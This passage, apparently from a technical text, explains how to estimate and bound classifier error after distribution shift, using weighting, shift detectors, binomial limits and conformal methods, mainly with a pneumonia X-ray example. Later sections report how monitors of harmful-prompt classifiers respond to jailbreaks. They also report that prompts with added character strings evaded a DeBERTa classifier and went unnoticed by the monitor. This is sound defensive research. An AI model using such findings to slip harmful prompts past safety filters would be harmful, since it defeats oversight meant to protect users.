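The weighted errors add up to 160 per 1,000 patients, so the estimated error rate is 16% instead of 12%. This estimate is less precise than the original because it depends heavily on the 200 older patients. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is 500 here, meaning that the 1,000 weighted patients are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones.

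These weights are valid only if patients of the same age are alike at both sites. The hospital can partly check this without diagnoses by using the weights to predict what share of patients the classifier should flag. If the prediction is 28% and the classifier flags 17%, the patients differ in more than age. A match is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the same X-ray carries the same risk of pneumonia at both sites.

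Importance weighting fails when the developer's data lack a type of patient that the hospital treats. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients are on dialysis and none of the developer's were. Their weight would be 0.10 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The formula leaves them out because it adds up only the developer's patients. If the error rate among the other 90% is 16%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 14.4% to 24.4%. Having very few such patients is nearly as bad. If the developer had tested two dialysis patients among 1,000 patients, each would have a weight of 50, and a single error would move the estimate by 5 percentage points.

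An X-ray has too many features for the hospital to count types of patient in a table, so developers train a second classifier to tell old data from new and calculate the weights from its odds. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) shows how this can fail unnoticed. Leong calculated weights from the embeddings of four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. For three of the four, the second classifier separated old texts from new ones perfectly, which implied that the new data contained almost nothing like the old texts. The software had a minimum weight of 0.1, so every old text got that weight and the weighting had no effect. The effective sample size was therefore 300 out of 300, which normally suggests that the old and new data are very similar.

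Some of this separation can arise by chance in small samples. For one of the three classifiers, Leong took texts from a single source and split them at random into 300 "old" and 200 "new" ones. The second classifier still told them apart with 94% accuracy on the texts it had trained on, but on held-back texts its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. Each text's embedding had 768 numbers, enough for the classifier to find accidental differences among 500 texts. A hospital should therefore test the second classifier on held-back patients before relying on its weights.

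Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the weights more varied for the two largest classifiers. Leong used the weights to adjust sets of possible labels, not to estimate error. All the old texts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the experiment is better evidence of how the weights collapse than of how well they work once the collapse is fixed.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

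Now suppose that the hospital's patients have the same ages as the developer's, but the classifier flags 17% of them instead of 24%. Pneumonia may simply be rarer at the hospital. If this is a pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the flag rate f depends only on the prevalence π:

f = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

π = (f − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

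For the hospital, this is (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.10, so about 1,000 of its 10,000 patients would have pneumonia. The classifier would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 900 other patients, for a PPV of 47%, compared with 67% in the developer's test. The hospital could also use the new prevalence to correct the scores with Bayes' rule.

The calculation works best for an accurate classifier. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, an error of 1 percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimated prevalence by about 1.4 points. If both were 0.55, the same error would change it by 10 points. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 1, the classifier would flag sick and healthy patients equally often, and the flag rate would contain no information about prevalence. For classifiers with more than two categories, the equivalent requirement is an invertible confusion matrix,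 the table of predicted against true categories. Rabanser and colleagues mention this condition in describing black box shift detection, which looks for label shift in a classifier's predictions.

The calculation can give a plausible prevalence even when the assumption is wrong. Sometimes, though, the result is impossible. For example, a flag rate of 8% would imply a prevalence of about −3%, so specificity must have changed.

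### Different patients with identical scores

The hospital's 17% flag rate has another possible explanation. Suppose only 2% of its patients have pneumonia, but another 8% have heart failure, which can cause fluid in the lungs. None of the developer's patients had heart failure, and the classifier gives patients with it the same range of scores as patients with pneumonia. It therefore flags 80% of them, and specificity falls to 0.843.

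| Among 10,000 patients | 10% have pneumonia | 2% have pneumonia, 8% heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Correct flags | 800 | 160 |
| False alarms | 900 | 1,540 |
| Missed pneumonia | 200 | 40 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.843 |
| PPV | 47% | 9% |
| Error rate | 11% | 15.8% |

In both situations, 10% of patients get scores typical of pneumonia and 90% get scores typical of healthy lungs, so each score is as common in one situation as in the other. No calculation on unlabelled scores can tell the two situations apart, however many patients are scored. If the hospital chose the wrong explanation, its doctors would expect about half of the flagged patients to have pneumonia when fewer than one in ten did.

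To tell the two situations apart, the hospital needs other information. Its records might show how many patients have heart failure. It could also have doctors check the diagnoses of 50 randomly chosen flagged patients. About 24 would have pneumonia in the first situation and about 5 in the second, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

Other methods estimate accuracy without estimating prevalence. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a confidence cut-off chosen so that the share of the developer's labelled test patients above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. The pneumonia classifier was correct for 88% of these patients, so the cut-off is the confidence level that 88% of them exceed, say 0.70. If only 81% of the hospital's patients exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy there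 is 81%.

This works if confidence falls in step with accuracy. In the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, accuracy fell almost to chance while confidence stayed fairly high, so the estimate would have been much too optimistic. The method also gives the same estimate for both situations in the table because their scores are identical, but their true accuracies are 89% and 84%.

Another approach, which needs no diagnoses, is to train the same network twice from different random starting weights and count how often the two copies disagree on new patients. If they disagree about 10% of the developer's patients and 20% of the hospital's, the error rate is probably higher at the hospital. But if both copies mistake heart failure for pneumonia, they will agree, and the hospital will underestimate the error rate.

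*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 measures of the classifier's output, such as its highest probability and the gap between its two highest. From these, a logistic regression trained on labelled data from the original site estimates the probability that each prediction is right, and the average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. A statistical test then compares the averages for the original test data and the new site. The classifier passes only if there is strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", because the classifier may be worse or there may be too few patients to tell.

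The filter did well on satellite images of land use from later years and different regions. With a margin of zero, it made the right decision 91.9% of the time on OOD images and wrongly approved 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. When accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, it never approved the classifier. Pouget and colleagues base that last result on about 8,400 of their nearly 29,000 experiments, but all the experiments reuse the same 46 batches of images and three trained networks in different combinations. They therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent experiments would. On CivilComments-WILDS, the dataset of online comments, the filter was right 93.3% of the time, but all the test comments were in-distribution.

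The guarantee on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are accurate on average at the new site, or if their error there is known. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions about how the sites differ. They suggest measuring the error by labelling a small sample from the new site. For example, if the method overestimates accuracy by 1 point at the original site and by 4 points at the hospital, the hospital should tighten its margin by 3 points. They note that the filter does not cover label shift and that they tested it only on overall accuracy. A hospital concerned mainly about missed pneumonia would need a version that estimates sensitivity.

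### Does accuracy at home predict accuracy elsewhere?

A hospital choosing between several classifiers may only need to know which is best. Researchers have often found that models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. If it holds, the hospital can choose the model that did best in the developer's tests, even if every model does worse at the hospital. More precisely, there must be a positive number a and a small number ε such that every model satisfies:

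|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one percentage point is harder to achieve.

Finding the line normally requires labelled OOD data. In 2022, Baek and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this requirement, called agreement-on-the-line. They found that when models' accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to lie on almost the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can use it to find the line and then estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

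Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that accuracy-on-the-line can result from averaging over different kinds of cases. Some researchers have taken it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell images with an abnormal finding from those without one, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across all of these test images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. They then used an optimisation method to search for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to be less accurate on those images.

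The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can reverse in most of the data and still be strongly positive overall. Suppose model A has higher ID accuracy than model B, and both classify 100 images from a new hospital. On 77 of them, A gets 60 right and B gets 62. On the other 23, A gets 20 right and B gets 14. Overall, A gets 80 right and B gets 76, even though B is more accurate on the group of 77.

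The researchers found such subsets in other benchmarks too:

| Test data | Images or comments | Largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS, one hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS, another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 52,823 | 25,000 |

Because a search through thousands of images could turn up a negative correlation by chance, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal persisted, though it was weaker, when the two sets used different types of network. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation close to zero, so the selected images were not simply the hardest ones.

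It is less clear what the subsets have in common. The selected X-rays included slightly more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs (68%, compared with 61% overall), and they differed somewhat in sex and race. These differences are too small for a hospital to identify the affected patients in advance. A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing the wrong model. The line can still be useful for predicting average accuracy, but the model with the best average may be a poor choice for many of the patients. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues trained on unbalanced data clearly show the same reversal, since those with the highest internal AUROC had the lowest AUROC at Indiana.

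### Detecting a shift and detecting harm

A hospital already using a classifier may want an alarm that goes off when new patients differ from earlier ones. A two-sample test compares two sets of data and estimates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for comparing classifier scores. For each possible score, it calculates the share of patients in each set who scored below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of last year's patients and 28% of this year's scored below 0.1, and no other score gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.12.

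Rabanser and colleagues compared many such tests on simulated changes to small images of digits and objects, allowing a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the classifier's output probabilities. It detected 19% of the shifts when given 10 images, 47% with 100, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest image noise only 10% of the time.

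A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on another range. The tests for shift detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that tests on individual inputs can be too sensitive for the same reason. In a hospital, a new X-ray machine might set off an alarm every week without changing any diagnosis. Tests can also miss a harmful shift. If a hospital moved from the first pneumonia situation to the second, its scores would look the same, so a test on them would detect nothing while PPV fell from 47% to 9%.

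Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a few labels to check whether a shift is harmful. They train a second classifier to tell old data from new, have a person label the examples it most confidently identifies as new, and measure the original classifier's accuracy on those examples. In their experiments, this distinguished harmful from harmless shifts with far fewer labels than labeling the full sample would require.

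Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect harmful shifts without labels. Their method, Detectron, trains extra classifiers that must still perform well on the original training data but disagree with the deployed classifier on as many new patients as possible. The training gives disagreement so little weight that disagreeing on every new patient counts for less than getting one more training example right. If the extra classifiers can still disagree on many new patients, the training data are compatible with several answers for those patients, and the deployed classifier's answers are less trustworthy.

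To set the alarm threshold, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times on batches of familiar patients. It raises an alarm if the new batch has a higher rate of contradictions than 95% of the familiar batches. Instead of counting contradictions, a variant measures how undecided the deployed and extra classifiers are as a group (their entropy).

Detectron can be impractical for a hospital because it needs the original training data, which a vendor may be unable to share, and has to train new classifiers for each check. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that avoids both requirements. During training, D3M learns a range of plausible outputs for each patient instead of a single one. It later draws many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges and finds the set that differs most from the classifier's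 usual predictions. D3M raises an alarm if this difference is unusually large compared with those found on familiar batches.

The table shows how often each method detected a shift using 10, 20 or 50 patients or images. The tumour images come from Camelyon17-WILDS, and the heart data are patient records from hospitals in different countries. Classifiers performed worse after both shifts.

| Method | False-alarm level | Tumour images: 10 | 20 | 50 | Heart patients: 10 | 20 | 50 |
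|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on outputs | 5% | 16% | 38% | 87% | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Detectron, contradictions | 5% | 97% | 100% | 96% | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| D3M | 10% | 89% | 93% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 69% |

With small batches, Detectron detected these shifts much more often than the ordinary two-sample test. D3M's results are not directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, but their figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which did better on the heart data. D3M's results varied widely between training runs. With 50 heart patients, its detection rate averaged 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so a hospital that trained the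 monitor once might get a very good or very poor one.

The false-alarm levels in the table apply to data with no shift, so they do not show how often a method raises an alarm over a harmless shift. That rate distinguishes a test for harm from a test for any change. Ginsberg and colleagues' main experiments contain only harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a harmless one, using hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed about as well on later patients, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change. This is encouraging, but it is one prediction task, and D3M's mathematical guarantee holds only under assumptions about the shift that a hospital cannot fully check without diagnoses.

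### Monitoring safety classifiers as prompts arrive

The tests above compare two fixed batches, whereas an online monitor decides after each new case in a stream whether to raise an alarm. Leong also tested such a monitor on the four classifiers that flag harmful prompts. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from the start of the stream.

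In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind, such as reworded harmful requests or prompts in a mix of languages. The monitor detected the change in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. It also raised an alarm after the change in the other 106, but these did not count because it had raised a false alarm before the change or on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, the monitor raised an alarm after about 40 new prompts on average. In a smaller experiment with real jailbreak prompts from public databases, it detected the change in 17 of 20 test settings, or 85% (95% confidence interval 64% to 95%).

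Even in the test with real jailbreaks, Leong simulated the onset by inserting them all at once after the 500th prompt. On a real service, new kinds of attack may appear gradually among ordinary traffic. In simulations of steady low-level contamination, about a fifth of the prompts had to be of the new kind for the monitor to detect the change 80% of the time. Methods that add up small deviations over time could detect a share of 4%, but only after more than 900 prompts.

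Leong also points out that the experiments measure a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The early prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would give the later prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. A detection rate of 17 in 20 therefore doesn't show that the monitor can detect a failing classifier.

False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers on streams of harmless prompts. These figures may be too low, because some of the prompts had also been used to set the thresholds. For one classifier, Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including computer code, creative writing and long conversations, to imitate the variety of a real service. That classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator can reduce false alarms by setting the threshold on representative traffic,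 but has to reset it when the traffic changes.

The monitor did worst when the classifier failed. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts that one classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, had scored as safe because of added strings of characters. When these prompts entered the stream, most of their scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they do not give a reliable detection rate. The same prompts raised the scores from another classifier, Llama Guard, and the monitor detected that change in 14 of 40 runs.

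## Upper bounds on error and what they assume

Error estimates made without local diagnoses can be wrong by an unknown amount. A hospital that confirms the diagnoses of some of its own patients can instead calculate an upper limit on the classifier's error rate at a stated confidence level. The limit still depends on assumptions about future patients.

### Limits from a labelled local sample

Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on n patients who have the disease, and the classifier misses k of them. The exact binomial limit, also known as the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the miss rate p at which so few misses would have a probability of only 5%:

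P(k or fewer misses among n positives, if the miss rate is p) = 0.05

With no misses, the left-hand side is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 positives this is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper limit as 3 ÷ n, which gives 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because a complication that has not happened yet may still happen. The exact limit rises to 1.6% if the classifier misses one of the 300 patients, and to 2.6% if it misses three.

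The precision of the limit depends on the number of positives, which can be far smaller than the number of patients. At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital has to examine about 15,000 patients to find 300 with pneumonia. It also has to diagnose them without relying on the classifier, because doctors who investigate only flagged patients will never find the cases it missed. To show that a spam filter blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate mail, a provider needs about 3,000 legitimate messages, none of them blocked.

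The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 positives are three scans each from 100 patients, and the classifier always gets either all three of a patient's scans right or all three wrong, the hospital has only 100 independent results, and the limit is 3%.

An upper limit helps check whether a miss rate is acceptably low, but it can mislead a hospital choosing between classifiers. Suppose classifier A misses none of 300 positives and classifier B misses 15 of 3,000. The limit is 1.0% for A and 0.8% for B, so B looks safer, although its observed miss rate is 0.5% and A's is zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper limits out of caution can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such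 limits compounds the pessimism.

### Cases missing from the sample

The binomial limit covers only the population that the hospital sampled. If a share u of future positives is of a kind that the sample did not include, the classifier might miss all of them. The limit then becomes:

overall limit = (1 − u) × limit for the sampled kinds + u

With a limit of 1% for the tested kinds of patient and an untested share u of 5%, the overall limit is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. Testing more patients of the same kinds would lower it by less than one percentage point, because even a perfect result on them would leave a limit of 5%. To bring the overall limit down to 2%, the hospital would have to keep the untested share to about 1% or send untested kinds of patient to a doctor.

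The hospital also has to justify its value of u. Past records can show how often new kinds of patient appeared, but they may be a poor guide to next year. If the hospital estimates a 95% limit for u from data as well, each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the hospital can be only 90% confident that both are high enough.

### Errors concentrated in a subgroup

A low average error can also hide a high error in one group. If the average error is ε and a group makes up a share g of the cases, the group's error could be as high as ε ÷ g. For example, a classifier with an average error of 2% makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If all 200 were in a group of 1,000 cases, that group's error would be 20%. In a group of only 200 cases, it could be 100%.

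*DriftGuard* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for toxicity classifiers, notes that coded language or abuse aimed at one identity can increase while the overall distribution of comments changes only modestly. A limit on the platform's average miss rate would then do little to protect the people targeted.

A separate limit for each group gives better protection but needs much more data. Suppose a hospital wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in all ten of its equally large patient groups. It can allow a 0.5% chance of error for each group, which requires about 530 positive cases per group, none of them missed. At a prevalence of 2%, that means diagnosing about 265,000 patients in total.

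### The worst error over a set of shifts

Distributionally robust evaluation looks for the highest error that a classifier could have under any shift in a stated set:

worst-case error = maximum error under q, over all distributions q in the set Q

For example, suppose 70% of a hospital's cases are outpatients, 20% are ward patients and 10% are in intensive care, and the classifier's error rates for these groups are 1%, 3% and 10% respectively. The worst-case error depends heavily on the choice of Q.

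| Shifts in the set | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Each group's share may at most double | 3.6% |
| Any mix of the three groups | 10% |
| Any subset of patients making up at least 10% of current cases | 23% |

In the second row, the worst mix is 40% outpatients, 40% ward patients and 20% intensive care patients. The third row gives the worst-group error. The fourth row gives the same result as the subgroup bound, because the set includes a subset that contains every patient the classifier gets wrong.

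A hospital can choose the set from its own history and plans. If no group's share has grown by more than half in ten years, allowing each share to double is fairly cautious, unless the hospital plans to open a large intensive-care unit. Researchers can also define the set by a maximum statistical distance from the test data. They then don't need to name the groups, but it is hard to say which changes at a hospital a given distance would cover.

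A wider set is more likely to include the shift that happens, but a set that is too wide produces a limit too high to be useful. The sets in the table contain only different mixes of patients already tested, so none covers a new scanner or a new disease. The group error rates are also estimates, so a cautious hospital would replace each with its upper limit.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound on a classifier's error at a new site T from its error at the original site S:

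error at T ≤ error at S + ½ d(S, T) + c + λ

It applies to every classifier in a set H, such as all the classifiers that a training method could produce. With unlabelled samples from both sites, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The terms on the right are:

- The error at S, which the developer can measure with labelled data.
- The divergence d(S, T). For any pair of classifiers in H, one can measure how often the two disagree at each site. Half the divergence is the largest difference between the sites for any pair, and it can be estimated from unlabelled data.
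- The sampling allowance c = 4√[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) ÷ m]. Here m is the number of unlabelled cases from each site. D is the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way.
- The best joint error λ, which is the lowest total of the errors at S and T that any single classifier in H could achieve.

Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. The filter should transfer well if the new user and the existing users generally agree on what is spam. Suppose that 10% of everyone's mail consists of newsletters that the existing users want and the new user considers spam. A filter that sees only the messages must misclassify each newsletter for either the existing users or the new user, so λ is at least 10%.

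The provider cannot check λ without labels from the new user, because the unlabelled mail looks the same whether that user likes newsletters or not. If the provider had enough labels to estimate λ well, it could measure the filter's error directly and calculate a binomial limit.

The other terms can also make the bound too loose to use. A linear classifier with 32 inputs has a VC dimension of 33. With 10,000 unlabelled patients from each site and δ = 5%, the sampling allowance is about 1.03. This is above 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound does not exclude any possible error rate. With a million patients from each site, the allowance alone is still 12 percentage points.

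The divergence can also make the bound too loose to be useful for flexible models. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from almost perfectly. For a set of classifiers that can do this, half the divergence is close to 1, so the bound allows almost any error rate. Yet their pneumonia networks ranked patients better than chance at unfamiliar hospitals. The bound helps explain what a classifier needs to transfer, but a hospital could not use it to approve one.

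### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. It works with any classifier and needs a labelled calibration sample that the developer did not use for training.

Each calibration patient gets a score for how badly the true label fits the classifier's output, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gave that label. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For n patients and a permitted error α, it is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The prediction set for a new patient contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

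The guarantee assumes that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This reasoning fails if the new patient comes from a different population.

A hospital can release patients whose prediction set contains only "healthy", flag those whose set contains only "ill", and ask a doctor to review the rest. A poor classifier can still meet the guarantee, but doctors will usually have to review more patients.

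The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the subgroup bound to people who are ill. If a share π of patients is ill and the allowed error rate is α, coverage among ill patients could be as low as 1 − α/π. With α = 10% and π = 22.8%, their guaranteed coverage is 56%. With the same α and a prevalence of 10% or less, they have no guarantee.

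Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of error, including the miss rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious threshold t that satisfies:

[n × R(t) + 1] ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

R(t) is the average miss rate on the n calibration cases. The added 1 treats the next case as if it had the worst possible result. With 1,000 cases and a target of 10%, the observed miss rate can be at most 9.91%. The method requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the error being controlled. The miss rate meets this requirement, but PPV does not.

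Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks which pixels of an image show a gut polyp. They calibrated it on 1,000 images with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half the splits. A hospital calibrates its model only once, so it may need a limit that holds with 95% confidence instead of on average.

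*Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies the same guarantee to lung scans. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports that accounting for the guarantee while training a tumour-marking model cut the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target.

### What weighting can restore

Conformal guarantees can fail badly at a new site. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes kidney-disease classifiers that were transferred from one public dataset to another, MIMIC, which contains US hospital records. The target coverage was 90%, meaning that the prediction sets should contain the correct label for 90% of patients, but they did so for only 22% to 25% of the MIMIC patients. For one classifier, every set contained a single label, so the output looked decisive even though about three-quarters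 of the labels were wrong. The paper recommends coverage as an immediate signal of distribution shift, but an operator needs the true diagnoses to calculate it.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that setting the threshold from importance-weighted calibration scores can restore the guarantee under covariate shift. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of aircraft-wing noise, using prediction intervals instead of sets of labels. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted test data but only 82.2% of the shifted data. With the true weights, coverage of the shifted data rose to 90.8%, but it varied more from trial to trial because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

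The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift themselves, but a hospital has to estimate them. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the weights must be exact or very accurate and that the covariate shift assumption must hold, which a hospital cannot confirm without diagnoses. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes a weighted version of conformal prediction for label shift. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) advises hospitals that know the new frequency of each diagnosis, for example from past records, to resample or reweight the calibration data to match it.

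In content moderation, the evidence for estimated weights is weak. When Leong compressed the embeddings of classifiers that flag harmful prompts, coverage on later texts rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 points for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat the measurement for other kinds of shift, and describes the method as a heuristic that has no guarantee and often failed in the tests.

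Another option is to keep the same threshold and add a penalty to the bound to account for the shift. The penalty depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between two distributions. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a paper on screening DNA orders for hazardous sequences, reports distances of 0.19 to 0.44 for a classifier tested on families of organisms missing from the calibration data. With an error target of 5%, a penalty of 0.19 would raise the bound to 24%, which is too high for most screening decisions.

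### Two attempts to bound medical decisions

Heart monitors in intensive care often raise false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used 5,037 such alarms from three US hospitals, 71% of them false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or passes it to staff for review. They wanted 95% confidence that no more than 5% of the silenced alarms were genuine, and used the exact binomial limit to check this.

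Syed and Yasaei had to correct the limit because they compared 885 combinations of thresholds and chose the best. For a single combination fixed in advance, 59 silenced alarms with no genuine ones among them would be enough to meet the 5% limit. Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among all 885 combinations raises the requirement to 191. When they instead chose the highest threshold whose observed error was within 5%, without this correction, the error on new alarms exceeded 5% in two-thirds of runs.

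On the dataset's standard test split, a simpler set of 59 thresholds met the 5% limit in all three training runs. On average, it silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones. In the worst run, it silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 genuine ones.

The 885 combinations met the 5% limit in 11 of 15 runs on different divisions of the data, but in only one run when the researchers chose the combination on one set of alarms and checked it on another. They estimate that all 15 runs would meet the limit with about 4,000 labelled alarms for calibration; they had 1,555. None of the 15 runs met a 2% limit. A 10% limit was easy to meet, but at that level the system silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, compared with 105 at the 5% limit.

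The system also did worse than its average when the monitor had no usable pulse signal. In that group, 7.5% of silenced alarms were genuine (16 of 213), above the 5% limit, compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) when the signals were complete. The calculation treats alarms as independent, although many came from the same recordings. The researchers did not test the system at another hospital.

Li and colleagues had far fewer labels. They took models that predict death from lung cancer within two years and tested them on 123 patients from a second collection, 28 of whom had died. They calibrated the thresholds on 31 patients in each of 200 random splits.

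| Method, for the model based on clinical data | Patients sent for review | Patients who died that the system had released |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original scores | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, scores corrected for prevalence | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The prevalence correction cut the number of reviews, which seemed to make the system useful, but it released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so a hospital that checked coverage alone would not have noticed the problem.

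Separate thresholds protected these patients mainly by sending nearly everyone to a doctor. With a 10% error target, the method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration sample to set a threshold for that outcome, but samples of 31 patients included only about seven deaths on average. Even with 61 calibration patients, the system sent 85% of patients for review. The study is retrospective and excludes patients whose two-year outcome was unknown, but it shows that a valid guarantee can be too weak to justify releasing anyone without review.

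### Safety integrity levels and restricted use

Engineers who certify critical equipment often use safety integrity levels, which set a maximum failure rate according to the danger. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists the levels that the international standard IEC 61508 sets for systems used only occasionally. If each missed positive counts as a failure, the rule of three gives the smallest sample that could support each level.

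| Safety integrity level | Failures per use | Positives needed, with no misses | Cases needed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500,000 |

Lohn pointed out that the best image classifiers of 2020 failed more than once in 100 uses even on familiar data, so they could reach only the lowest level. He argued that testers must also measure OOD performance, because real use will include unfamiliar inputs. Detecting those inputs is not enough when no person is available to take over. He proposed that certifiers define several degrees of unfamiliarity, estimate how often each will occur, and set a permitted failure rate for each.

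Suppose 95% of cases are familiar and have a failure rate of 1%, 4% are slightly unfamiliar with a rate of 5%, and 1% are very unfamiliar with a rate of 50%. The overall failure rate is 1.65%, and the very unfamiliar cases account for nearly a third of the failures. These cases are the hardest to collect for a test. Lohn suggests adding artificial examples. He found that the accuracy of five image networks generally fell gradually as he blurred, darkened or partly covered photographs. But photographs altered in these ways are a poor substitute for cases of a disease that was missing from the training data.

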